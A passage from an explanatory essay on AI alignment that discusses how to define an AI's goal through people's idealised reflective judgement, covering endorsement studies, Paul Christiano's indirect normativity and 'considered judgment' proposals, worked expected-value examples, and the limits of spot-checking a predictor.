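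Researchers could also use the judgements that people later endorse, for example by showing the doctor her past decisions and asking which she now considers mistakes. But people may endorse whatever they have just heard a good case for. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Researchers could check for this by giving half the participants an argument that a decision was mistaken and the other half an argument that it was right. If each half accepted what it was told, their endorsement would be evidence of little more than persuasion. Asking again some months later would also help.

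### Defining the answer without computing it

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a more ambitious approach. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) specified a goal for a machine indirectly, through a hypothetical process. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI, but thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a post from Christiano's blog, applies the idea to single actions. It defines an action's value as how good a person would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The machine estimates that judgement from whatever evidence it has, without having to run the process.

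When the machine is uncertain, it chooses the action with the highest expected value, which may not be the action that the idealised verdict would most likely favour. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the doctor would favour Alice after reflection, and would rate giving the medicine to Alice at 10 and to Bill at 6. There is a 40% chance that she would favour Bill, and would rate giving it to Alice at 0 and to Bill at 10. The expected value of choosing Alice is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and that of choosing Bill is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6. The machine should choose Bill, although the doctor would probably have favoured Alice.

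We could test such a machine on shorter processes that people can complete. If it gives a 70% probability to many predictions about a month's reflection, about 70% of them should come true. Passing this test would not show that it could predict the results of a century's reflection, since patterns that hold over a month may not hold for longer.

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* tries to avoid this problem by breaking reflection into short steps. The doctor has a few days to answer a question, and can consult a predictor about any related question. The predictor is supposed to give the answer she would reach with a few days and the same help. If her answers always match the predictor's, Christiano counts them as her considered judgement. In 99% of cases the predictor answers alone. In the other 1% the doctor goes through the process herself, which checks the predictor and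 gives it new data.

The checks are practical because each takes days rather than a century, but they can miss a lot. In 1,000 questions, the doctor would answer about ten herself, and a predictor that was wrong 10% of the time would have a 35% chance of passing all ten checks. The predictor also has to learn from relevant questions. Because nearly all random strings of text are gibberish, a predictor trained on them could be right about nearly all of them and still be wrong about every question that anyone cared about. Christiano therefore has it train on the kinds of question that come up while the doctor is answering others.

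A further difficulty is that more than one set of answers can pass. Suppose that if the predictor told the doctor that Alice should get the medicine, she would decide that need matters more than the queue, and if it told her that need matters more, she would decide that Alice should get the medicine. Suppose also that she would reason in the same way about Bill and the queue. She would then always agree with a predictor that favours need and Alice, and also with one that favours the queue and Bill. Asking her more often would not show which predictor is right, because she would confirm the answers of whichever one she had consulted.
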